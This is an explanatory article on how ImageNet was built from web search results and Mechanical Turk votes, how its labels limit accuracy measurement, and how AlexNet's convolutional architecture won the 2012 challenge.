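# ImageNet, AlexNet and how far human labels can carry machine perception

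## Supervised learning and computer vision before ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that paid workers sorted into about 22,000 categories. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network, now called AlexNet, on part of it. AlexNet named the objects in new photographs far more accurately than any competing program. Computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images, soon switched to neural networks.

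Training adjusted AlexNet until its answers came close to the labels people had given its training photographs. A network trained this way may inherit human mistakes and stop at the human level, or it may come to see better than the people who labeled them. Researchers still disagree about which to expect, and for which tasks.

### Learning from labels

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "Burmese cat" for a photograph of one. Supervised learning means training a model to reproduce the labels on a set of examples so that it can label new ones. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in the review *Deep learning*, explain it with a program that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. Suppose the picture shows a dog and its label is "pet". The model turns the pixels into four scores, one for each category, and before training those scores are more or less arbitrary: say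 0.5 for house, 0 for car, 2 for person and 1 for pet. A formula called the softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(pet) = e¹ / (e⁰·⁵ + e⁰ + e² + e¹) ≈ 0.21

The model gives "person" the highest probability, 0.58, so its answer is wrong. The loss measures how wrong it is as a single number. For this kind of task, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled category, "pet", which here is −ln 0.21, or about 1.55. If training raises the pet score to 3 and lowers the person score to 1, the probability of "pet" rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24.

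The scores depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large network may have hundreds of millions of them. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent uses a few examples at a time to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until the average loss stops falling.

The label affects this procedure only through the slope of the loss with respect to each category's score. That slope is the model's probability for the category, minus 1 if the category is the labelled one. For the dog picture, the slope is −0.79 for "pet" and +0.58 for "person", so training raises the pet score and lowers the person score. If a worker had labelled the picture "person" by mistake, the same calculation would have lowered the pet score.

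Researchers call wrong labels label noise, and it matters a great deal what kind of noise it is. Imagine that workers mislabel 30% of the photographs of Samoyeds, a fluffy white breed of dog, and scatter their mistakes over a thousand categories. If nothing in a photograph gives away that its label is wrong, a model reaches the lowest average loss by putting a probability of 0.7 on "Samoyed" and a sliver on everything else. Its first guess is then right every time, though its teachers were right 70% of the time. Now imagine that the workers call 60% of Samoyeds white wolves. The lowest loss goes to a model whose first guess is "white wolf". Random noise can wash out and systematic noise cannot. (The first case is also a best case, because a network with enough weights can memorise individual mistakes.)

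Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychology to separate the sources of such errors. They write the label that person *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

Y(i,j,t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i,j,t)

Here μ is the true label, and β is the difficulty of the item, for example because an object is blurred or half hidden. ρ is a person's lasting tendencies, such as a lack of expertise, and σ is passing lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. When the labels are categories, the plus signs are more schematic than literal, but the model is still useful. Asking more people averages away σ, and much of ρ if their tendencies differ. It does little about β, because a picture that misleads one careful person will probably mislead the next. Chew and colleagues tested the model on a language task, not photographs, though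 they expect the logic to carry over.

### Test sets and error rates

A low loss on the training examples doesn't prove that a model will work on new ones, since it could have memorised them. Researchers therefore divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between versions and settings, and they hold back the test set until the end. In the yearly ImageNet challenge, these sets held roughly 1.2 million, 50,000 and 150,000 images, according to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that introduced AlexNet.

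Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the model's first guess doesn't match the label, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its first five guesses does. LeCun and colleagues show one network's ranked guesses for a photograph of a Samoyed: Samoyed, papillon, Pomeranian, Arctic fox, Eskimo dog, white wolf, Siberian husky. With the label "Samoyed", the network is right on both measures. If the label were "Arctic fox", the fourth guess, the answer would count as a top-1 error but not a top-5 error. If it were "white wolf", the sixth guess, the answer would count as an error on both.

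Top-5 error, the looser measure, allows for limits in the labels as much as in the models. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how each photograph in the classification task has a single correct label. A photograph of a desk may well show a lamp, a screen and a cup, so top-1 error can penalise a program for naming a real object that the label leaves out.

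### Features designed by hand

A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness, which are a poor basis for identifying what the photograph shows. LeCun and colleagues point out that two Samoyeds in different poses and places may look very different at the level of pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against similar backgrounds may look nearly identical. A program therefore has to compute features from the pixels, which are quantities that stay stable when the pose or light changes but differ from one kind of animal to another.

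In the mid-2000s, people designed the features, and the computer learned only how to use them. In a lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) traced this approach to the late 1950s, when a hand-crafted feature extractor supplied the input to a simple classifier that learned from examples.

A typical system used SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. The program took small patches across the photograph, divided each into a 4 × 4 grid of cells, and recorded how strongly the brightness changed in each of eight directions in each cell. This gave a descriptor of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers for each patch, the form described in *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (2015). A clustering algorithm then sorted descriptors into groups, called "visual words". *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features* (2015), for example, sorted about a million descriptors into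 1,000 visual words. The program could then describe any photograph by counting how often each visual word occurred in it.

The count ignores where the patches were in the image. To recover some of the layout, *Car Type Recognition with Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which used the method as its conventional baseline, made one count for the whole image and one for each quarter, 5,000 numbers in all. It then fed these to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between categories.

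Only the last of these steps used human labels. A designer chose how to compute the 128 numbers, and the clustering found the visual words without labels. If the descriptor discarded the detail that separates a Samoyed from a wolf, more labels could not recover it.

### Small datasets

The datasets of the time suited this style of work. Caltech 101, built by Fei-Fei Li and colleagues in 2003, held about 9,000 images in 101 categories. Li personally checked the candidate images from Google's image search over a few months, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 images per category. The pictures were also more uniform than real scenes, since the makers had mirrored the aeroplanes and motorcycles so that they all faced the same way.

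PASCAL VOC, a yearly European challenge that began in 2005, used more realistic scenes but only 20 categories, and by 2010 it had 19,737 images. Tiny Images (2008) was far larger, with some 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for nouns in the dictionary WordNet, but each picture was only 32 pixels square and nobody had verified the labels. Russakovsky and colleagues judge that the dataset's many errors made it less suitable for evaluating algorithms.

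Few researchers saw a lack of data as the field's main problem. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, recall that most were focused on algorithms, and they describe a dilemma that helps explain why. A hand-designed template for "dog" had to reflect a huge variety of dogs, but no one could study a huge number of pictures to design it. For researchers committed to hand design, a much larger dataset was therefore less useful than it might seem.

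Status also helped keep attention on models rather than data. "Prestige comes from building models," Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student, told Schwarz (2025) in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*. Accounts like hers come from people whose emphasis on data proved right, and they probably make the rest of the field look more obtuse than it was. PASCAL VOC's organisers plainly cared about data, but they and their contestants used it largely to compare algorithms and gave much less thought to whether the data was limiting the algorithms.

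### Neural networks out of favour

Neural networks were the obvious candidate for using more data, since they learn the features and the classifier together, but they were unfashionable. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (Wang and Raj, 2017) dates the perceptron, a one-layer network, to 1958. Backpropagation, which computes the slope of the loss for every weight by working backwards from the output layer, spread in the 1980s and made deeper networks trainable. In the 1990s banks used Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques, but attempts on larger and more complex images went badly, and many researchers moved to support vector machines.

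Part of the reason, according to LeCun and colleagues, was that researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima, settings of the weights from which no small change reduces the loss even though much better settings exist. Getting stuck this way turned out to be rare in large networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues blame the earlier failures on a lack of computing power and labelled data.

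Rough arithmetic suggests that Caltech's image labels supplied little information relative to the number of weights in a neural network. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton note that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits on average. Thirty training images in each of Caltech's 101 categories therefore supply at most about 20,000 bits. A document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998, small by later standards, had 60,000 weights.

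Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. It was reasonable for reviewers to want that insight. People can examine the idea about vision behind a hand-designed feature, which they can't do directly with a long list of learned weights.

Researchers dispute how completely the field neglected neural networks. LeCun and colleagues wrote that it had "largely forsaken" them. A rebuttal, *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, calls this misleading and cites a 2011 traffic-sign contest in which a network had half the error rate of human readers. The contest shows that neural networks were winning before AlexNet, but it is weaker evidence about the mid-2000s or about photographs of everyday objects.

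Around 2006, a group that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had brought together trained networks one layer at a time without labels, with each layer learning to reconstruct the activity of the layer below. The researchers then adjusted the whole network on a small labelled set, which worked well for recognizing handwritten digits and detecting pedestrians. They called these two stages pretraining and fine-tuning. The terms now cover any training on one large dataset, with or without labels, followed by further training on a smaller dataset for the intended task.

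A linear probe takes less computation to test what a network learned in pretraining. The researcher freezes the network and uses labelled examples to train only a linear classifier, which computes weighted sums of the network's internal features. If the classifier does well, the features already contained the information in a form that a very simple rule could use.

### What human labels are for

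Human labels are used to train a model, to evaluate it, and to define what counts as the right answer. The same labels often serve all three purposes, which makes the purposes easy to confuse. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 200 papers that applied machine learning and found 103 that relied on human labelling. In 94 of them the labels were used to train the model, often with a portion held back to test it, and in 6 they were used only for evaluation.

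Label errors affect training and testing differently. In training, random errors may cancel out, as in the Samoyed example. Northcutt and colleagues (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, note that some past research treated label noise as minor partly for this reason. They object that people then assume test labels are correct just because they come from the same source as the training labels.

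If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model that names every object correctly will have a 5% error rate, while a model that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, will have an error rate of zero. Such a test cannot show that a model has become more accurate than its labellers, because each correction of their mistakes counts as an error. Scores on ImageNet nevertheless became the field's measure of progress, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines under what conditions a better score is evidence of better image classification in general.

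Defining the right answer is the least visible job, because much of it happens before anyone labels a picture. Somebody decides that "Samoyed" is a category, that each photograph gets one label, and who settles disagreements. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects to the usual treatment of all disagreement between labellers as noise, since it assumes one true answer where there may be several plausible ones. Chew and colleagues allow for both possibilities with two versions of their model, one with a single truth for each item and one in which the truth can vary by person.

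A dog's breed does not depend on its label, and a pedigree could show that the worker's label was wrong. Whether a comment is hateful depends much more on people's judgement. Where human judgement is the standard, a model can be more consistent than any one labeller, but it is hard to say what seeing better than all of them would mean. The meaning is clear for a tumour, because a biopsy can check both the model's answer and the doctor's.

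## 2006 to 2010: building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began thinking about a much larger dataset in 2006 and started to build one after she joined Princeton University in January 2007. She had learned from Caltech 101 that vision programs tended to do better with larger and more varied training sets. According to Understanding AI, she also kept returning to the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that the average person could recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, far more than the 20 in the PASCAL VOC dataset.

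Li and Krishna explain that ImageNet was based on the assumption that even the best algorithm would generalise badly if its training data did not reflect the real world. They also compared machine learning with childhood learning. By one estimate, a six-year-old has seen about 3,000 distinct objects and has learned enough from them to help tell apart 30,000 more categories. Schwarz reports Li's view that a program might need a thousand pictures of German shepherds before it could recognise one at a glance. The comparison with children is loose, since nobody names a thousand German shepherds for a child.

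Colleagues were doubtful. "I think you've taken this idea way too far," a mentor told Li in 2007. Jia Deng, the graduate student who became lead author on the first ImageNet paper, recalls another objection, that there was no point attempting thousands of kinds of object when programs could not recognise one well. This was reasonable while people still designed the features by hand. Li's main ally among the senior faculty was Kai Li (no relation), an expert on data storage who was already working on image search.

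### Categories from a dictionary

Li needed a list of things to collect pictures of, and she found one through her office neighbour, the linguist Christiane Fellbaum. Fellbaum had spent 20 years on WordNet, a database of English words that the Princeton psychologist George Miller began in 1985. Miller thought that the mind stores words in a network of related meanings. Experiments later supported him by showing that people recalled "house" faster if they had just seen "dwelling".

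WordNet groups words that share a meaning into synsets, short for "synonym sets", each with a brief definition. It also links each synset to broader ones, so husky leads to working dog, then dog, canine, carnivore and mammal. Li modeled the name ImageNet on WordNet's, and each ImageNet category is a synset.

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) set a target of 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets, or about 50 million pictures. WordNet has a separate synset for each meaning of a word, so the side of a river and a financial institution are different categories even though both are called "bank". But the categories came from English vocabulary, and a photograph can't always show the difference between them. For example, "two-year-old horse" is a synset, but few people could tell one from a three-year-old in a picture. WordNet also has thousands of nouns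 for kinds of people, most of which the ImageNet team later withdrew.

### Ten thousand candidates for each category

The team first gathered candidate pictures from Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, using every synonym in the synset as a query. Each search engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team needed more queries. It had two ways of getting them:

- The program added a word from a broader synset if that word also appeared in the definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the program also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound".
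- It translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using the versions of WordNet that exist in those languages.

After removing duplicates, the team had more than 10,000 candidate images per synset on average. It needed that many because only about 10% of search results showed the right thing, according to an earlier estimate that Deng and colleagues cite. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would yield about 1,000 good images, the top of the target range.

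The share of correct candidate images varied widely between synsets. In *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, a talk at Carnegie Mellon University, Li (2010) reported that on average 26% of the candidates for 1,180 mammal synsets were right. The figure was 80% for the bottlenose dolphin and 74% for the Burmese cat, but 4% for the walrus and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar. Some extinct or obscure animals had only about a hundred candidates before any were rejected.

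Search engines also favour pictures with the subject in the centre. Li and Krishna recall that the top results for "German shepherd" were neatly centred portraits, so the team added queries such as "German shepherd in the kitchen". This only partly helped. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023) analysed the training pictures on which workers had drawn boxes around the objects. The centre of the box fell within the middle 0.82% of the picture's area in more than 30% of cases, and the exact centre of the picture was inside a box 84% of the time.

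### Nineteen years of work

Somebody now had to discard the wrong pictures. Li first hired Princeton undergraduates, and her 2010 talk includes the sum that ended this plan. For 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidates each, and three people checking every candidate at two pictures per second, the work would take

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds ≈ 19 years

That is 19 years without sleep. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need more than 80.

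The second plan was to have a computer program do some of the sorting. In *Where have we been?*, a 2017 talk, Li and Deng explain that they gave it up because a dataset built by a program can only match the best algorithms of its day, whereas one built by people can take machines further. Their worry was sound in this case, since a program that recognises only side views of dogs would throw out the other views, and no later model could learn from the missing pictures. But the same argument applied to people would limit a model to human ability, and it leaves out random mistakes, which training can average out.

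In the summer of 2008 the team discovered Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay people around the world to do them. ImageNet grew from no pictures in July 2008 to 3 million by December, in more than 6,000 synsets.

### The question on the screen

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a grid of candidate pictures for one synset, with its definition and a link to Wikipedia, and had to click on every picture that contained the thing described. The team wanted variety, so it told workers to include pictures in which the object was half hidden, shared the frame with other objects or appeared several times.

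Some workers clicked without reading the definition, which caused errors when a familiar word had an unfamiliar sense. One WordNet synset for "keyboard" is a holder with hooks for hanging keys, and one for "box" is a marked area on a baseball field. So Li's team added a short quiz on the definition. Workers could also report that a synset was impossible to picture.

So an ImageNet label records only that several workers agreed a picture contained the thing somebody else had searched for. No worker chose the best name for the picture or listed what else was in it. For a photograph of a whippet asleep on a sofa, workers would have confirmed either "whippet" or "sofa", so its label would have depended on which search found it.

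This way of asking made it much easier to collect specific labels. An earlier project, the ESP game, paired players online and had them type words for a picture until they agreed. Players in a hurry typed "bird" much more often than "sparrow", because people tend to name things at a middle level of detail. Deng and colleagues found that the game's labels clustered at that level, while ImageNet had many more at finer levels, including 147 categories of dog. Few workers could have named a whippet unprompted, but many could compare a photograph with a Wikipedia page. Much of the expertise in the labels probably came from whoever first wrote "whippet" beside the photograph on the web, and the workers then removed photographs that didn't match.

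The yes-or-no question also makes it easy to accept images of similar things. A worker who sees only the word "whippet" has no reminder that Italian greyhounds exist and look much the same.

### How many votes a picture needed

Workers made mistakes and disagreed with each other, so the team collected several votes on each picture. A fixed number of votes would have been wasteful for easy categories and too few for hard ones. Deng and colleagues instead took a random sample of the candidates for each synset and had at least ten workers vote on each picture in the sample. From these votes they worked out how likely a picture was to be good after any smaller number of yes and no votes. Their results for two synsets were:

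| Votes so far | "Cat" | "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

For the remaining candidates, the team kept collecting votes until the probability passed a threshold. The paper does not state the threshold, but suppose it was 0.95. Two yes votes would be enough for "cat", because they give a probability of 0.97. For "Burmese cat", two yes votes give 0.83 and three give 0.90, so the picture would go to more workers.

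To estimate how many more votes a picture needs, it helps to turn the probabilities into odds, the chance that the picture is good divided by the chance that it isn't. For "Burmese cat" the odds after one, two and three yes votes are about 2.2, 4.9 and 9, so each further yes roughly doubles them. If that continued, a fourth yes would bring the odds to about 18, a probability just under 0.95, and a fifth to about 36, or 0.97. This fits the paper's remark that "Burmese cat" might need five workers. For "cat", the second yes multiplies the odds by nearly six.

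When two workers said that a picture did not show a Burmese cat, there was still a 12% chance that it did, compared with 2% for "cat". A no vote almost exactly cancelled a yes vote, so two yes votes and one no gave about the same probability as a single yes.

The method's weak point is its definition of a "good" picture. The only standard the paper gives is the workers' own majority view, so the table shows how well two or three votes predict the opinion of a larger crowd. If most workers mistake some other brown, short-haired cat for a Burmese, more votes will make the procedure more confident in the wrong answer.

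The team saw that the size of the disagreement was informative in itself. A 2009 poster by the ImageNet team scored each picture by the entropy of its votes,

d = −(f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂ (1 − f))

where f is the share of yes votes. If all ten workers agree, d is 0. If eight say yes and two say no, it is 0.72, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when they split evenly. Averaged over a synset, the score shows how hard people find that category. Workers tended to agree most about categories at the middle level, such as "bird", that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had called "basic" in the 1970s. For some synsets no picture ever won a majority, and Deng and colleagues concluded that pictures could not easily illustrate those.

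### Size and accuracy

The 2009 paper described 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 synsets, an average of about 600 per synset. They covered 12 branches of WordNet: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools, flowers and fruit. More than half of the synsets had over 500 pictures, but about a fifth had very few. The team hoped to reach 50 million pictures within two years, but by August 2014 ImageNet held only 14,197,122, in 21,841 synsets, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. ImageNet does not own the photographs. Its website describes the dataset as a list of web images for each synset, which researchers may use for non-commercial purposes.

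To measure accuracy, the team sampled 80 synsets at each level of the mammal and vehicle branches and had a separate group of people check every picture in them. On average, 99.7% of the pictures were labeled correctly. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test pictures from the yearly challenge themselves and found 5 errors, which is also 99.7% accuracy.

Both checks measured whether the pictures contained what their labels named, so a picture of a whippet on a sofa would pass as either "whippet" or "sofa". They could not show how often another category would have described the picture better, and later audits that looked for this found many more problems. People who don't know a breed well can also make the same mistakes as the original workers.

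The 2009 paper offers some evidence that human checking made the images more useful for recognition. In one test, a simple program classified photographs of 16 kinds of mammal from another dataset. For each photograph, it found the 100 most similar ImageNet pictures, comparing them pixel by pixel at a size of 32 × 32, and used their categories to choose an answer. The program did better with pictures that workers had approved than with the raw search results. Using full-size pictures and SIFT features improved the results further, and with those features a larger collection worked better than one limited to 100 pictures per category.

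More data helped in this 2009 experiment, but one result supported the doubters. A method using SIFT features and 100 pictures per category beat the pixel method using the whole collection, so better features helped more than additional data.

The ImageNet team also tried to show that their pictures were more varied than those in Caltech 101. They averaged all the pictures in a category into one image and measured its file size. If the animal always stands in the same pose, the average keeps a recognisable outline and the file is larger. For elephants, okapis, pandas and platypuses, ImageNet's averages were blurrier and their files smaller than Caltech 101's. ImageNet was about as varied by this measure as Caltech 256, a successor to Caltech 101 designed to be more varied.

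### The workers and what the work cost

By Li and Deng's count, 49,000 workers from 167 countries labelled pictures for ImageNet. PD Soros, a fellowship programme that profiled Li, puts the number at 48,940 and says the team downloaded nearly a billion images. Accounts differ on how many people saw each picture. Li's plan assumed two to five, under the voting rule the number varied by category, and Understanding AI reports that the lab could afford three people for each of the 14 million images in the final dataset.

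Deng and colleagues did not report what they paid workers. Li discussed pay in her 2010 talk, with a slide headed "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" She then showed survey data on Mechanical Turk workers and, for comparison, the income of a typical Stanford graduate student. She also pointed out that ImageNet had hired more than 25,000 people during a recession.

Adams, Hara and colleagues measured pay across the whole platform in *A data-driven analysis of workers' earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, recording 2,676 workers as they did 3.8 million tasks. The median wage was about $2 an hour, and only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum. The average employer paid over $11 an hour, but low-paying employers posted far more of the work. The logs run from September 2014 to January 2017, after ImageNet's main labelling had ended, so they can only suggest what ImageNet's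 workers earned.

In December 2021, Han and colleagues repeated the labelling of the challenge set's 1.28 million training pictures, which gives a better idea of the cost. They hired workers in the United States and showed them 48 pictures at a time, mixing each original ImageNet picture with three new ones from Flickr. Workers earned $1.50 for 480 pictures, or $10 an hour at the median time of nine minutes. They took a little over one second per picture, about half the speed that Li had assumed. The researchers rejected 7.8% of the submissions for carelessness. Including Amazon's 20% fee, the labelling cost about $24,000.

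Han and colleagues estimate that ten votes per picture, which they take to be the original practice, would have cost $240,000. That probably overstates the number of votes, since Deng and colleagues describe ten or more only for the first sample in each synset. But the estimate covers only the 1,000 challenge categories. At Han's rates, one look at a picture costs about 0.4 cents, so three looks at each of the 14 million accepted pictures would cost roughly $160,000. If nine candidates failed for each one that passed, and each needed as many looks, the total would be ten times that. Li writes in her memoir that her lab spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". The original workers probably earned much less than $10 an hour.

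In the replication, Han and colleagues also tested how consistent the judgements were. In the first round, with one worker per picture, workers selected 71.8% of the original ImageNet pictures. They then showed the remaining 28.2% to workers again. Workers selected just over half of these the second time, which brought the total to 86.7%. They did not select about 170,000 pictures in either round.

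If the first-round misses had been random, the second round should have recovered about 72% of them, the same rate as before, bringing the total to 92%. The total fell short because the missed pictures were harder than average. Some were borderline, and some of the original labels were wrong, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. The result does not mean that 13% of the labels are wrong, because the original procedure asked several workers and the repeat asked only one or two. It does show how much a single hurried yes or no can vary, and why the 99.7% figure depended on combining votes.

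### Choosing 1,000 categories

The full dataset was too large for most research groups to use. In a 2010 talk, Li described an experiment with 10,000 categories and 9 million pictures, where training one conventional method took the equivalent of six years on a single processor. Its accuracy was 6.4%, which was much better than the 0.01% expected from random guessing but still far too low to be useful. For the public challenge that began in 2010, the organisers cut the list to 1,000 categories.

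Russakovsky and colleagues describe how they chose the categories. The main rule was that no category could be a broader version of another. If the list included both "dog" and "husky", a picture of a husky would have two correct answers but only one label. In the first year, the organisers drew synsets at random from those available, then removed the obscure ones by hand.

In 2011 the organisers added a task in which programs had to locate the object as well as name it, and they changed 321 categories. They removed "New Zealand beach", for example, because a beach has no clear edges to draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. The list has not changed since, and researchers now call this version ImageNet-1k.

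The training pictures came from ImageNet, with 732 to 1,300 per category in the 2012 version. The organisers gathered new pictures by the same procedure and randomly assigned 50 per category to validation and 100 to testing. The test data therefore had the same biases as the training data, including the search engines' tendency to return centred objects and the workers' willingness to accept pictures that nearly fit the category.

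The rule against overlap applied only to WordNet's hierarchy, so a photograph could still show two listed things at once. The challenge also changed what the labels meant. A worker had agreed that a picture contained a whippet, but the organisers treated "whippet" as the one correct answer out of 1,000. The list included 120 dog breeds, so 12% of those answers depended on workers, most of whom had no training in telling dogs apart.

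## 2010 to 2012: AlexNet and the ImageNet challenge

The only task in the first ImageNet challenge, in 2010, was to give up to five names for the object in each test photograph. Eleven teams entered, and their top-5 error ranged from 28.2% to 78.7%, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. The winning team, from NEC Labs America and two American universities, started from SIFT descriptors, like the systems of the mid-2000s, and classified the images with a support vector machine. The runner-up, Xerox Research Centre Europe, used the Fisher vector, which keeps more detail than a count of visual words because it also records how far the descriptors in each group lie from the group's average and how widely they scatter.

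Xerox won in 2011 with an error of 25.8%. Its team used very long Fisher vectors, compressed them to make the training set manageable, and trained a separate linear classifier for each of the 1,000 categories. In 2012 the best team using hand-designed features, the ISI laboratory at the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, and Xerox's error rose to 27.1%. The best hand-designed system improved by about two points from 2010 to 2012, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the organisers changed the test photographs and some of the categories between years.

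Another of the six teams in 2012 was SuperVision, from the University of Toronto. Its members, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, instead trained a neural network directly on the colours of the pixels. The network's top-5 error was 15.3%.

*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) gives the museum's account of how the entry came about. Sutskever thought that neural networks would keep improving with more data and saw ImageNet as a chance to show it. In 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, a fellow graduate student, to take on the project. Krizhevsky was skilled at making programs run fast on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that draw 3D scenes in computer games, and had already written a program that trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. He extended it to use more than one GPU, ran it on a computer with two NVIDIA cards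 in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. Hinton credited Sutskever with the idea and added, "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize."

### Convolution

AlexNet is a convolutional neural network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across a picture. At each position the program multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products.

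A 3 × 3 filter in which each row is −1, 0, 1 detects vertical edges that are bright on the right. On a patch where each row of brightness values is 10, 10, 200, each row gives −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, and the three rows total 570. On an evenly lit patch the total is 0. Sliding the filter over the whole picture therefore produces a map of where these edges are.

A designer could choose a filter's weights by hand, much as SIFT's features were designed by hand. In a convolutional network, the weights start as random numbers and gradient descent adjusts them. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces a map. The next layer's filters run over the whole stack of maps at once, so they can detect combinations of edges, and later layers can detect combinations of those.

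A convolutional network builds in two assumptions about pictures. The first is that neighbouring pixels matter to each other more than distant ones, so each filter can be small. The second is that a pattern worth finding in one place is worth finding everywhere, so the same weights can be used at every position. These restrictions give the network far fewer weights than an unrestricted one and make it easier to train, though *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper, acknowledges that they may make the network's best achievable performance slightly worse.

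Convolutional networks were decades old by 2012. Kunihiko Fukushima created the first multilayer one in 1979 (Durham University, *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI*, 2024), and Yann LeCun's group was training such networks to read handwritten postcodes by 1989.

### The eight layers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron (a unit that computes one weighted sum) takes every number in the previous layer as input. The team shrank each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and fed the network a smaller square cut from it, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue.

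| Layer | What it contains | Output (height × width × maps) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 34,944 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,456 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,120 |
| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 663,936 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,624 |
| 6 | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 37,752,832 |
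| 7 | 4,096 neurons | 4,096 | 16,781,312 |
| 8 | 1,000 neurons | 1,000 | 4,097,000 |

The first layer's 11-pixel filters move four pixels at a time, so its maps are only 55 positions wide. The paper gives the input square as 224 pixels wide, but the filters do not fit that width evenly. A width of 227 works, since (227 − 11) ÷ 4 + 1 = 55, and later versions often use it. Pooling after layers 1, 2 and 5 shrinks the maps further. The last layer produces the 1,000 scores that go into the softmax.

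The weight counts follow from the sizes. A filter in layer 1 has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights plus one more number, the bias, that the program adds to the sum. With 96 filters that makes

96 × (363 + 1) = 34,944

Layer 6 takes its input from layer 5 after pooling, when the maps have shrunk to 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers. Each of its 4,096 neurons has a weight for every one of them, plus a bias:

4,096 × (9,216 + 1) = 37,752,832

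The whole network has about 61 million weights, which the paper rounds to 60 million, and layer 6 holds 62% of them. Weight sharing keeps the total down. If every neuron in layer 1 had its own weight for every input number, that layer alone would need more than 40 billion weights.

The convolutional layers hold under 4% of the weights but account for most of the computation, because the network reuses each filter at every position. The workshop slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* count 630 million connections, fewer than a tenth of them in the three fully connected layers. When the team removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, top-1 error rose by about two points.

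### Speed: rectified units and two graphics cards

After computing its weighted sum, a neuron passes the result through a simple function. Earlier networks usually used the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which flattens out near 1 for large sums and near −1 for very negative ones. AlexNet used f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units with this function are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs.

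The difference matters because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of these functions together as it moves back through the layers. At x = 3 the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so hardly any of the correction reaches the earlier layers, while the slope of a ReLU is 1. In the team's test on CIFAR-10, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached 25% training error in a sixth of the iterations that the same network needed with tanh. The test measured training speed, not final accuracy, but the team needed the speed. They write that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the traditional functions.

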